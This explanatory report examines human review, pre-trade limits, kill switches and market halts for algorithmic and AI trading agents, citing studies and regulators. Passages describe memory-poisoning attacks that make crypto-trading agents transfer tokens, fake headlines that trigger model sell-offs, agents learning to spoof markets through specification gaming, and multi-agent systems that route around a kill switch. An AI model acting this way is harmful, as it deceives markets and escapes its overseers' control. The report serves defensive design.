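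A very rich firm could hire the reviewers, but their review would still delay each decision. Over short periods, the typical price change grows with the square root of time. A share whose price varies by 30% a year typically moves by about 0.07% in 30 seconds of trading, or 7 cents on a $100 share. In a heavily traded US share, the gap between the best bid and the best offer is often only a cent or two. A market maker's quote, or an order to cancel it, would therefore be out of date by the time anyone approved it.

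Reviewing a sample costs less. If a fault affects a share p of the orders and reviewers check n orders at random, the chance that at least one faulty order is among them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of orders are faulty, checking 300 random orders gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty order. One reviewer needs two and a half hours to check them, during which the firm sends 9 million orders. A hundred reviewers need 90 seconds, during which it sends 90,000. Sampling can therefore catch a fault that loses money slowly, if the reviewers can recognise a faulty order.

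### Do reviewers notice the errors?

Rare errors are hard to spot. If one order in 10,000 is faulty, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order sees a faulty one about every 83 hours, or once in two working weeks. Even if she catches 90% of the faulty orders and wrongly stops only 1% of the sound ones, she stops about 110 sound orders for every faulty one. Her colleagues will complain, and she will learn to approve orders she would otherwise have stopped. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings at once was probably used to meaningless warnings.

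Experiments on automation bias show that people can miss events when they rely on a computer aid to point them out. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that pointed out events. When the aid missed an event, the students using it noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted gauges they knew were accurate.

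Expertise only partly protects people from following a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time, and the least experienced 80%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 46% and 20%.

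A 2025 trial with a language model had a similar result. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, six written cases with advice from the model. The researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice given to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. All the doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, which is 25 times as long per case as the half-minute allowed for an order above. The course warned them about automation bias, which is roughly what Article 14 calls for, but it did not prevent the planted errors from lowering their scores.

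The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, and the extra work made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A firm that makes traders justify each refusal in writing, but not each approval, is probably encouraging them to approve. The experiment also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

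None of these participants were traders. Traders have their own money or bonuses at stake, which may make them more attentive, but a trading firm would also expect them to stay attentive all day.

### Do they override the right decisions?

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make imperfect forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

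Overriding algorithms has had mixed results in practice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a tool that recommended which products to stock. The overrides cut profitability by almost 6% overall but raised it for newer products, which had little sales history for the tool to learn from.

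This is decent evidence for the first argument in favour of a human in the loop, but weak support for letting people second-guess every decision. People add something when they know what the machine does not, and finance has many such cases, including a pending merger or a client about to default. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pools 106 experiments and finds that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

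In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and draws on similar evidence to argue that most of them ask for oversight people cannot provide. Green also argues that the policies do harm. The promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, and when the system fails, the official overseeing it is blamed instead of those who chose or built it. He proposes that an agency should have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works in practice before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it.

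Green wrote about governments, but his argument carries over easily to finance. A bank that names a human approver for each trade can tell its regulator that a person is in control. Even a weak reviewer catches some errors, and waiting for her limits the damage the system can do in a minute. But a firm can get the same protection by limiting the number of orders per minute, without pretending that anyone has read them.

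### One agent, with and without approval

Nearly all this evidence comes from fields other than trading. In *AllPath*, Tian Zhang (2026), an independent researcher, reports on an AI trading agent that he ran under both arrangements. The agent ran on a paper account, which trades at live market prices with pretend money. A second account mirrored his real holdings without sending any orders.

The agent, built on Claude models, keeps a file for each strategy with the reason for holding a share and the rules for buying and selling it. Ordinary code without AI checks the rules against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's conditions are met, the code either sends an order immediately, within set limits, or queues it for Zhang to approve, depending on the strategy. Every night the agent reviews the day and may propose changes to its strategies. Code checks that each proposal is consistent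 and does not alter the agent's authority.

For two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve every change from the nightly review. For the next five weeks, these changes took effect automatically if they passed the code's checks. Changes that the agent proposed while chatting with him needed his approval throughout.

| Source of the proposals | Check | Proposals | Result | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
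| Nightly review, 11–27 August | Code, then Zhang | 6 | 4 approved, 2 rejected | Median 8.8 hours |
| Nightly review, 27 August–2 October | Code only | 56 | All applied | About 2 minutes |
| Chat, 28 August–2 October | Code, then Zhang | 57 | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts | Not reported |

Both rejected changes came after share prices had risen too far to trigger the agent's instructions to buy when they fell. The agent proposed buying nearer the current price. Its reasoning was coherent and its proposals broke no limit. Zhang refused because he thinks the semiconductor business moves in cycles and expected prices to come back down. The code could not settle a disagreement about the market, and the study does not show whether Zhang or the agent was right, because it does not report the account's returns.

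One of the changes he approved fixed a real fault that the agent had noticed. A rule limited a holding to less than "12", meaning 12%, but the rest of the file expressed shares of the portfolio as decimals, such as 0.2 for 20%. Read as a decimal, 12 means 1,200%, so the limit could never take effect.

Decisions on the first six proposals took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, the longest of them over a weekend. Such delays hardly matter for a strategy that runs for months, but they matter more for individual orders. According to the agent's notes, approval lagged by roughly 20 to 120 minutes on volatile shares. In one case, a rule to sell the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038. The gap fits the square-root calculation, in which a share with 30% annual volatility typically moves about 0.7% in an hour, and chip shares are more volatile than that.

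During the automatic phase, the agent added 19 new rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. He describes this as oversight that happened later instead of disappearing. That is fair for a slow strategy with pretend money. With real money, eight days would be a long time for a bad rule to run, although he notes that he may not have removed a rule because it was wrong.

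Zhang's monitoring also depended on what the screen showed. Once, all four live strategies were left in draft status for days, so nothing was monitoring their stop-losses (rules that sell a share if its price falls too far). Every page still showed the strategies as normal. Zhang found the problem by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label.

The study cannot show that either arrangement is safer. It has one operator, who is also its first author, and the automatic phase followed the approval phase in a different market. Zhang was not risking real money, so nobody knows whether doing so would have made him more careful or more anxious. He approved 93% of the chat proposals, which may mean that they were good, that he had already agreed to them in conversation, or that he had stopped reading closely. He also handled only about 75 proposals and orders in 38 trading days, or about two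 a day, on a system he had built himself.

### The regulators' change of mind

In October 2024, Breeden still considered it an open question where firms could let AI decide alone and where they needed a person in the loop. A year later the Bank held its three roundtables, for large international banks, banks focused on the UK, and insurers. Several participants said that as AI becomes more complex, firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs (Bank of England, 2026). Participants also raised doubts about the human in the loop. A reviewer who cannot follow a model's reasoning has little basis for judging its decisions.

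The Bank of England also runs a consortium of experts from finance, technology firms and universities. At its February 2026 meeting, members expected human review to come under increasing strain as firms move AI agents from the back office into markets (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). One member thought errors could become so numerous and varied that firms would have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time, not just its output. Members disagreed about whether one definition of "human in the loop" could serve every sector.

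Many of the people in these discussions work for firms that would have to pay for the reviewers, so they have an interest in concluding that people can't review every decision. The arithmetic still supports that conclusion, at least for fast trading. In June, Breeden dismissed having a person in the loop for every agent action, and she was thinking of payments as well as trading. Shoppers have mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchase themselves, but technology firms and operators of payment systems are working to automate that last step, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge. Having to approve each item would defeat the purpose. Breeden suggested that the rules may need more sophisticated ways of governing agents and assigning accountability, but she didn't specify them. Her objection was to requiring approval of every action, which leaves room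 for people to approve some.

### Where approval still works

A rough test is whether the review saves more than it costs:

p × d × L > c + D

A review is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than c + D, where p is the chance that the decision is faulty, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, L is the loss if she does not, c is the cost of her time, and D is the cost of the delay. Take an order with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, a potential loss of $1,000 and a reviewer who catches half the faults. The review is worth 5 cents, while 30 seconds of her time at $50 an hour costs 42 cents. With the same odds and Citigroup's $48 million loss, the review is worth $2,400, which would pay for 48 hours of her time. Citigroup's algorithm was going to spread the sale over the day anyway, so a ten-minute delay would have cost little.

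A person can easily approve changes to a strategy. One review of a new rule covers all the orders it produces, which may number in the thousands, and the firm can usually wait until morning for it. The reviewer can also understand what she is judging, such as whether a limit of "12" makes sense, instead of guessing at the purpose of a single order.

A person can also approve each new model before it is used, provided the firm controls when it arrives. Members of the Bank's consortium complained that outside suppliers change their models at short notice and that firms have little control over these changes. Firms that want an approval step therefore need a contract that lets them postpone an update or keep the old version while they test the new one.

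Large and irreversible actions, such as a big sale or a payment to a new recipient, are still good candidates for individual approval, but the reviewer needs current information. AllPath's approval screen shows the price when the rule fired, the current price and the difference between them. In its demonstration data, a rule to buy the chipmaker AMD below $155 fired at $154.62, but the price has since risen to $164.15. The new price gives a reviewer good reason to decline a purchase they would probably have approved if they had seen only the original request.

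It is harder to decide whether a person should approve actions that reduce risk. AllPath's strictest stop-losses go through without approval, so that an account isn't stuck with a falling share while the person who would approve the sale is asleep. But the mutual fund group's sale in 2010 was also meant to reduce risk, and it was big enough to help bring down the market. A second person should check the settings before a sale of that size starts, even if the seller is in a hurry.

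Firms should also require a person to approve any change to what an agent may do without asking. AllPath's agent can rewrite the reasons for a trade and the rules for making it, but the code rejects any proposal that would let a strategy trade without approval or switch off its monitoring. Only Zhang can make those changes.

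## How do firms build human limits into systems that trade on their own?

In Zhang's system, code enforces the person's final authority over the agent by rejecting certain changes. Trading firms use the same arrangement at far higher speed. People set limits in advance, such as the largest order a program may send, and software checks every order against them in microseconds.

### One order through the checks

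Suppose a program at a market-making firm generates an order to buy 2,000 shares at £10.01, when the last trade was at £10.00. All the firm's orders go through one computer, its gateway, which runs a series of pre-trade controls. The controls are standard, but the numbers are invented.

A price collar blocks an order if its price is too far from a reference price, such as the last trade. If the last trade was at £10 and the collar is 3%, the program can bid up to £10.30. A bid of £10.01 would pass, but the collar would block a bid of £100.10 caused by a misplaced decimal point.

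The gateway then checks the order against limits of 10,000 shares and £100,000. The order is worth £20,020 and is well within both. A firm needs the two limits because 10,000 shares carry much more risk at £200 each than at £2.

A message-rate limit caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations a program can send in any one second. A repeated-execution throttle switches off a strategy after it has run a preset number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Both can catch a program stuck in a loop, even if each order looks normal.

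Next comes the position limit:

H + B + q ≤ P

Here H is the number of shares the program already holds, B is the number in its open buy orders, q is the size of the new order and P is the limit. B belongs in the sum because all the open orders could trade at once. If the program holds 45,000 shares and has open orders for 4,000 more, a new order for 2,000 brings the total to 51,000. With a limit of 50,000, the gateway rejects the new order even though it passed every earlier check. A capital threshold similarly limits the firm's total money at risk across all its programs and shares.

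An order that passes the firm's checks goes to the exchange, which has checks of its own. Under rules in the FCA's handbook, British trading venues must limit how many orders each member can send per second and be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders. Meanwhile, the firm's software monitors the trading program and alerts staff if trading looks disorderly, with a kill switch as the last resort.

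### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule under which the SEC fined Knight. Before the SEC adopted it in November 2010, some brokers let clients send unchecked orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, a practice known as naked access. A broker with access to an exchange must now reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, and orders that look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but gives no numbers, so each broker decides what is appropriate, at the risk that the SEC will later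 disagree.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU, sets more detailed rules. A firm must test an algorithm on systems separate from those it trades with, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. Before release, the firm must also limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. Once the algorithm is running, the firm must apply the pre-trade controls described above.

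Each year the firm's risk managers write a validation report on its algorithms and controls, and senior management must approve the report. The review includes a stress test in which the systems must handle twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. Knight's router averaged about 7,400 trades and about $850,000 in losses every five seconds. The regulation sets no deadline for the people who receive the alert. According to its preamble, they should act as soon as possible, allowing for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense.

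In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national markets regulators, published non-binding guidance on applying these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It draws on a joint review of firms' pre-trade controls, carried out after Citigroup's mistaken sale caused the Nordic flash crash of 2022. The review found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices differed widely and were not always robust.

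The guidance distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. According to *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA wants firms to write the hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible. Firms should also apply the limits cumulatively, so that a program can't avoid them by splitting one large order into many small ones, according to the consultancy Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. Similarly, Citigroup's basket got through because the London desk limited each stock but not the total.

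Under ESMA's interpretation, a firm is engaged in algorithmic trading if software chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a trader has to authorise the order. A bank therefore can't avoid testing an AI agent by having a person approve its orders. The rules don't cover software that only points a trader to an opportunity, unless an algorithm then executes the trade.

### Where to set the number

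Knight's router built up about $6.65 billion of positions, long and short combined, in 45 minutes, an average of $148 million a minute. The table shows when a limit on that total would have stopped the router, and what Knight would have lost, if the positions and the loss had both grown at a constant rate.

| Limit on total positions | Router stops after | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
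| $145 million | 59 seconds | $10 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $2 billion | 13 minutes 32 seconds | $138 million |
| None that could block an order (what happened) | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even the $2 billion limit would have saved Knight about $320 million, but only if it applied to the sum of purchases and sales. Knight's $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales left a net position of only $350 million. A $500 million limit on the net position, which many traders would regard as the better measure of market exposure, would probably never have stopped the router.

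A firm can work out a limit from the loss it is prepared to bear:

C = L / m

A firm can set the limit on its total positions by dividing the largest loss it can accept by the fraction of the positions' value it expects to lose in getting rid of them. Knight lost about 7% of its positions' value, so a firm that can bear a loss of $10 million and expects to lose the same fraction should set its limit at about $145 million.

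The strategy may need a higher limit than that. Suppose a firm's largest total position each day averages $200 million, with a standard deviation of $50 million, and follows a normal distribution. A limit of $300 million would interrupt sound trading on about six days a year, whereas a limit of $350 million would do so about once in three years. In a fault like Knight's, the higher limit would add $3.5 million to the loss. If the firm expects such a fault once in a hundred years, the added loss averages $35,000 a year. The lower limit causes five or six more false stops a year, so it is worth having only if each false stop costs less than about $6,500.

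This calculation makes loose limits look better than they are because it ignores other market participants' losses. It also underestimates the number of false stops, because real positions don't follow a normal distribution and tend to be largest on the busiest days. Those are the days when stopping does the firm the most harm and other investors most need it to trade. In the flash crash of 2010, firms' own safety thresholds led some to stop trading, which helped to drain liquidity from the market.

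If tight limits often block sound orders, staff will ask for higher limits or learn to dismiss warnings, as the Citigroup trader did. A crude position limit can even block a sale that would reduce the firm's risk, so the check has to account for whether an order increases or reduces the position. The EU regulation lets a firm release a blocked order in exceptional cases, if the risk function verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

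According to Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data, document their reasons, and involve trading, risk and compliance staff. Including people from outside the trading desk is sensible because traders earn more when limits are loose, while the rest of the firm bears much of the damage when they are too loose.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

Pre-trade controls cannot cancel orders already waiting at an exchange. The European Commission's regulation therefore requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue where it trades. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times be able to cancel orders themselves or reach someone who can.

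This duty covers only cancelling orders. A separate provision on testing requires firms to be able to switch off an algorithm when stressed markets make this necessary. Knight would have needed both abilities, because its router would have replaced any orders that staff cancelled.

Neither step undoes a completed trade. If Knight had used a perfect kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions. Someone would then have had to decide whether to sell them at once at poor prices or slowly, with the risk that prices would move further against the firm.

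A switch can also create risk by interrupting a hedge, a trade meant to offset the risk of another. Say a market maker sells a customer £5 million of a fund that tracks the FTSE 100, without owning it, and its program starts buying the underlying shares to protect the firm against a rise in the index. If someone triggers the switch when the program has bought only £2 million of shares, the firm is left exposed on the other £3 million, and a 1% rise in the index costs it £30,000. A trader then has to finish the hedge by hand, even though the program was working properly.

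When a firm stops trading, other investors lose the quotes it had been offering. If the firm is one of a handful that do most of the trading in a share, the gap between the best bid and offer may widen sharply until the firm resumes trading.

Firms benefit from having several ways to stop a trading program. A firm might block only orders that enlarge a position, so that the program can still reduce its holdings. Under ESMA's guidance, a monitoring alert can lead to a response planned beforehand, such as stopping an algorithm in one instrument or market, or withdrawing it. According to Macfarlanes, the trader in charge and an independent risk function should both monitor the program. The trader is more likely to understand what it is doing, and the risk manager has less reason to hope that it will recover its losses.

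A limit on positions or losses doesn't depend on the cause, so a firm can set one without foreseeing the fault that will trigger it. This partly answers an old objection to kill switches and limits, that someone has to foresee what will set them off. Engineers who had foreseen Knight's fault would have fixed it, but Knight could have set a $500 million limit without knowing that old code was running on one server. People do have to foresee the form the damage will take, though, and some forms set off none of the usual limits. A program that manipulates prices may keep its orders and positions small and make money every day.

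### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten British principal trading firms of various sizes, which trade with their own money, apply these rules. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so that orders that breached a limit could not leave the firm, and most matched the controls to the type of algorithm and asset. Firms introduced new algorithms gradually, in some cases starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

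Most of the weaknesses were in how people managed the controls. Some firms hadn't written down who was responsible for a given control, and some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, which limited their ability to challenge the traders. Some lists of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate them. A limit can work perfectly for years despite these gaps, but they become a problem when it blocks something during a crisis and nobody knows who may change it.

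Testing was also uneven. Some firms regularly ran their algorithms through past periods of market stress and added new episodes as they occurred, but others tried only a narrow range of scenarios. Firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some did not understand well how the suppliers had developed them.

The FCA's review of ten firms is fairly good evidence that specialist firms normally set limits in advance, though the sample is small. The FCA relied on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings, and it does not describe testing whether any firm's gateway would stop a bad order. After the review, it obtained attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will fix problems, from two of the firms, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

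### When the system learns

Pre-trade controls are unusually well suited to AI because a limit of 50,000 shares holds whether a fixed rule or an AI agent produced the order. Testing is less well suited because it relies on a program behaving after release much as it did before.

If a program passes all n independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, it could fail about once in every 3,300 decisions. An agent that decides once a minute through London's trading day makes 510 decisions, so at that rate it could fail about once every six or seven trading days. Reading the code reduces this uncertainty for a program that follows fixed rules, but an agent has no such rules to read.

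The calculation also assumes that the live market resembles the tests and that the program stays the same, and neither assumption is safe for a learning system. Aldridge and colleagues point out that adaptive learning complicates traditional validation because the behaviour being examined keeps changing. Under ESMA's guidance, firms should consider testing again after they retrain a machine-learning component, and should watch for small recalibrations that add up to a material, untested change. The yearly stress test helps little because doubling the volume of messages shows whether the computers can keep up but reveals little about what the agent will decide.

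*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study published in April by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), considers what could go wrong. The AFM had found in 2023 that machine learning was already widespread in algorithmic trading, but fully autonomous trading by AI agents is still uncommon, and people normally design the approvals and governance around it. Agents also reach the market only through brokers and trading venues, which have their own access controls.

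One of the AFM's main concerns is specification gaming, in which a system does well on the objective it was given but misses what its designers meant. Its example is an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to ignore the finish line and drive in circles collecting bonus points. A trading algorithm could do something similar by spoofing, which means placing orders to create a false impression of demand. It might learn that it can sell at a higher price if it first submits buy orders that draw in other buyers. The standard reward described by Aldridge and colleagues, return divided by volatility, has no term for misleading other traders, so spoofing would count as a success.

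The gateway's limits would probably let a manipulative strategy through, because its orders could be small and close to the market price, and a loss limit doesn't stop a profitable strategy. The EU regulation requires automated surveillance for market manipulation, but its preamble allows alerts to arrive as late as the next day. By then, an algorithm that trades in milliseconds could have repeated the manipulation many thousands of times.

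Penalising manipulation in the reward may help, but the AFM warns that this may not remove the behaviour and that later training can weaken the penalty's effect. A model's performance can also drift as the market changes, even if nobody touches the code. The AFM therefore wants firms to record each version of a model, its retraining, any change to its objective and every human intervention. It also wants regulators to watch what models do in live trading instead of relying on built-in constraints. On 1 April it had also announced that it would build ESMA's expectations into its own supervision, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*. The AFM's argument that self-learning algorithms could engage in spoofing rests on academic research and analogy. It reports no case of one doing this in a real market,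 which may mean that such spoofing is rare or that it is hard to detect.

An outsider can change an agent's behaviour too. The AFM describes research on agents that trade cryptocurrency and keep a long-term memory of messages and past events. Attackers could plant false instructions in that memory to make an agent transfer tokens without authorisation, and the instructions kept affecting its behaviour afterwards. The attack didn't alter the model or its code, so a review of either would not have detected it. A cap on transfers, stored where the agent couldn't change it, would at least have limited the loss.

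### Several agents, one task

Many designs divide a trading decision among several agents. In FS-Reasoning Agent, which Aldridge and colleagues review, one agent studies facts such as prices and news while another studies opinion and market mood. Another agent combines their conclusions into a trade, and yet another uses the results to adjust how much weight each side gets next time. An engineer who tested each agent alone might still not know how the group will trade once the weights have changed.

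Limits on individual agents add up. If five agents may each hold £1 million of the same share, the firm may end up with £5 million of it while every agent obeys its limit. The practical solution is to count the firm's total position at the gateway, which all orders pass through. Dividing a firm-wide limit by five wouldn't work because, as the AFM notes, agents may create other agents and their number may change during the day.

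A group of trading agents is harder to stop than a single program. If staff shut down only the agent that sends the orders, a supervising agent may treat the interrupted sale as unfinished and assign it to another agent. A kill switch for the group has to cut off its members' shared access to the market.

The AFM also proposes that every agent able to send, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it, and that any agent it creates should inherit its regulatory status. A firm could then trace an order to the responsible sponsor even if the agent that placed it had existed for only ten minutes. The firm would still need a working limit to stop the orders while it contacted the sponsor.

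Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for assuming that a system has clear boundaries when it is released and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. The trading regulation relies on some of the same assumptions when it requires firms to test and authorise each algorithm. It works better because it also requires controls on every order, whichever algorithm sent it.

### Designs with no limits outside the model

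Specialist firms have had years to build such controls. Many people now building trading agents start from published academic designs instead. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 of these designs. Two experts rated how well each design would cope with market stress and with attack. The study also checked the ratings against the code for the seven designs whose code had been released.

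None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. A kill switch has to work without that delay, particularly if the model has malfunctioned. No paper describes both tracking where news came from and checking it against other sources before acting on it. None of the seven code releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. Two run code written by the model on the user's computer without isolating it, and four lack a component that their paper or documentation describes. In QuantAgent, the missing component is the agent responsible for risk.

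A gateway can enforce a limit of 1,000 shares by comparing two numbers. Instructing the model never to hold more than that may work nearly all the time, but on every order the model has to take the limit into account, apply it correctly and disregard any text that contradicts it.

To estimate the losses that the missing controls could lead to, Wang and Saxena gave three commercial language models a position in a share and showed them a fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They did the same when shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a US technology company, in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made decisions this way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. A control that could stop orders without input from the model, combined with hard loss limits outside the model, prevented the crashes.

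The simulation is a severe test because every agent sells its entire holding in one order, and all the orders arrive within one decision cycle. Real investors would hold different shares and run their agents at different times. The controls also worked in a market built to contain the problem they address. The finding about the designs is better supported, but it also has limits. None of the seven releases contains code for sending orders, so whoever connects one to a broker has to write that part and could put limits there. The ratings also involve judgement, and those based on the code agreed with those based on the papers in only 39 of 63 cases.

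It is not known whether people who build on these designs add limits. The most popular design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but stars measure interest rather than use. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting model failures. That figure covers all AI at banks, most of which probably has nothing to do with trading.

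An investor who connects such an agent to a US broker gets the protection of Rule 15c3-5, which requires the broker to check every order before it reaches an exchange. But the broker's thresholds mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent could lose all of a $5,000 account on one fake headline without coming near any of them. Robinhood, which Wang and Saxena report had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September, keeps an agent's money apart from the customer's main portfolio, so she should normally lose no more than she gave the agent. To cap her losses below that amount, she needs a limit that the agent can neither change nor bypass through persuasion.

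## Do trading halts and slower markets give people time to act?

An investor can cap her own agent's losses, but she can't control anyone else's agent. When many programs sell at once, only the markets they trade on can hold all of them back. Exchanges can stop trading for some minutes after prices have moved too far, or they can build a small delay into every trade. Regulators designed the halts partly to give people time to think, while the economists and exchanges behind the delays wanted to end the races between fast traders.

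### Halting one share

The US rule for single shares is called limit up-limit down. Exchanges began applying it in April 2013 as one response to the 2010 flash crash. It sets a band around each share's price, and the band moves during the day.

Shares in most large companies may trade only within a band of 5% on either side of a reference price, which is their average price over the past five minutes. A share that has averaged $100, for example, may not trade below $95 or above $105. If a faulty program keeps selling until the cheapest offer is $95, the share enters a limit state, in which trading can continue at $95 but no lower. Normal trading resumes if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for at least five minutes, and every other US trading venue has to stop trading it too.

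The band follows the price, so it catches sudden moves better than steady ones. If a share falls by s dollars a minute, its average over the past five minutes is about 2.5 × s above its current price P. The price therefore reaches the lower band when

P ≤ 0.95 × (P + 2.5s)

which works out at a fall of roughly 2% a minute. A share that loses 1% a minute can fall by 10% in ten minutes without a pause. That suits the rule's purpose, since people have some chance of noticing a ten-minute slide for themselves.

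During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The listing exchange publishes the price at which the share would reopen and the number of shares that still lack a buyer or seller. Trading firms use the time to check whether their programs caused the price move, whether their data feeds are working and how much they stand to lose. Brokers call clients. Many market makers' programs switch off when trading pauses, and a trader has to decide whether to turn them back on. The exchange then reopens the share with an auction that fills all the orders it can at a single price.

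A trading pause in one share cuts the loss per minute in that share (r in the formula for losses) to zero while people continue to detect and diagnose the problem. A five-minute pause is long enough to find a misplaced decimal point, but Knight's staff failed to find their fault in 45 minutes, and pausing one share would not have stopped the router from trading the other 153. According to the SEC's order, the router accounted for more than a fifth of the volume in 75 shares and helped to move their prices by over 5%. In many of the other shares, the price probably moved too little to trigger a pause.

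### Halting the whole market

The US also halts its entire stock market if the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the thresholds are:

| Fall from the previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

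The halt covers shares, options and share index futures, so traders can't move from one to another. Exchanges adopted the first version after the crash of October 1987. The present thresholds date from 2013. The previous ones began at a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the flash crash of 2010 fell just short of that. Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 would not have reached even the present thresholds, since the European index fell just over 4%. Britain has no halt of this kind, and the London Stock Exchange stops trading in shares one at a time.

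A 15-minute trading halt gives officials at the exchanges, the SEC, the CFTC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve time to compare what they know on a conference call. They can check that clearing houses, which guarantee trades until the two sides settle, are receiving their payments, and exchange staff can start working out which trades were obvious errors to cancel. Fifteen minutes is too short to decide policy carefully. In March 2020, when the pandemic led to the first market-wide halts since 1997, the Federal Reserve announced its largest measures on a Sunday evening, after a weekend with the stock market closed.

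### March 2020

The 7% threshold stopped the market four times in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and other financial firms studied the four days and reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, calming the market without doing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds, and the SEC made the rule permanent the following year.

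The closing prices support this only weakly. On three of the four days the index finished lower than it was when trading halted, and nobody knows how it would have behaved without a halt. The group's members also run or use the system they were judging. But the halts began and ended without technical failures, even though the first one surprised traders who had never seen one, and on 16 March the index ended the day a percentage point short of the next threshold.

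It was also obvious that investors were selling because of the pandemic, so nobody had to find out which program was at fault. March 2020 is therefore decent evidence that a halt can interrupt a panic safely, but it provides little evidence about whether 15 minutes would be enough to diagnose a software fault.

### 1,278 pauses in a day

US share prices dropped at the opening on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. According to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a research note by the SEC's staff, the limit up-limit down rule caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, most of them early in the session. If the pauses had been spread evenly over an hour, a new one would have begun about every three seconds, so no team could have considered each one.

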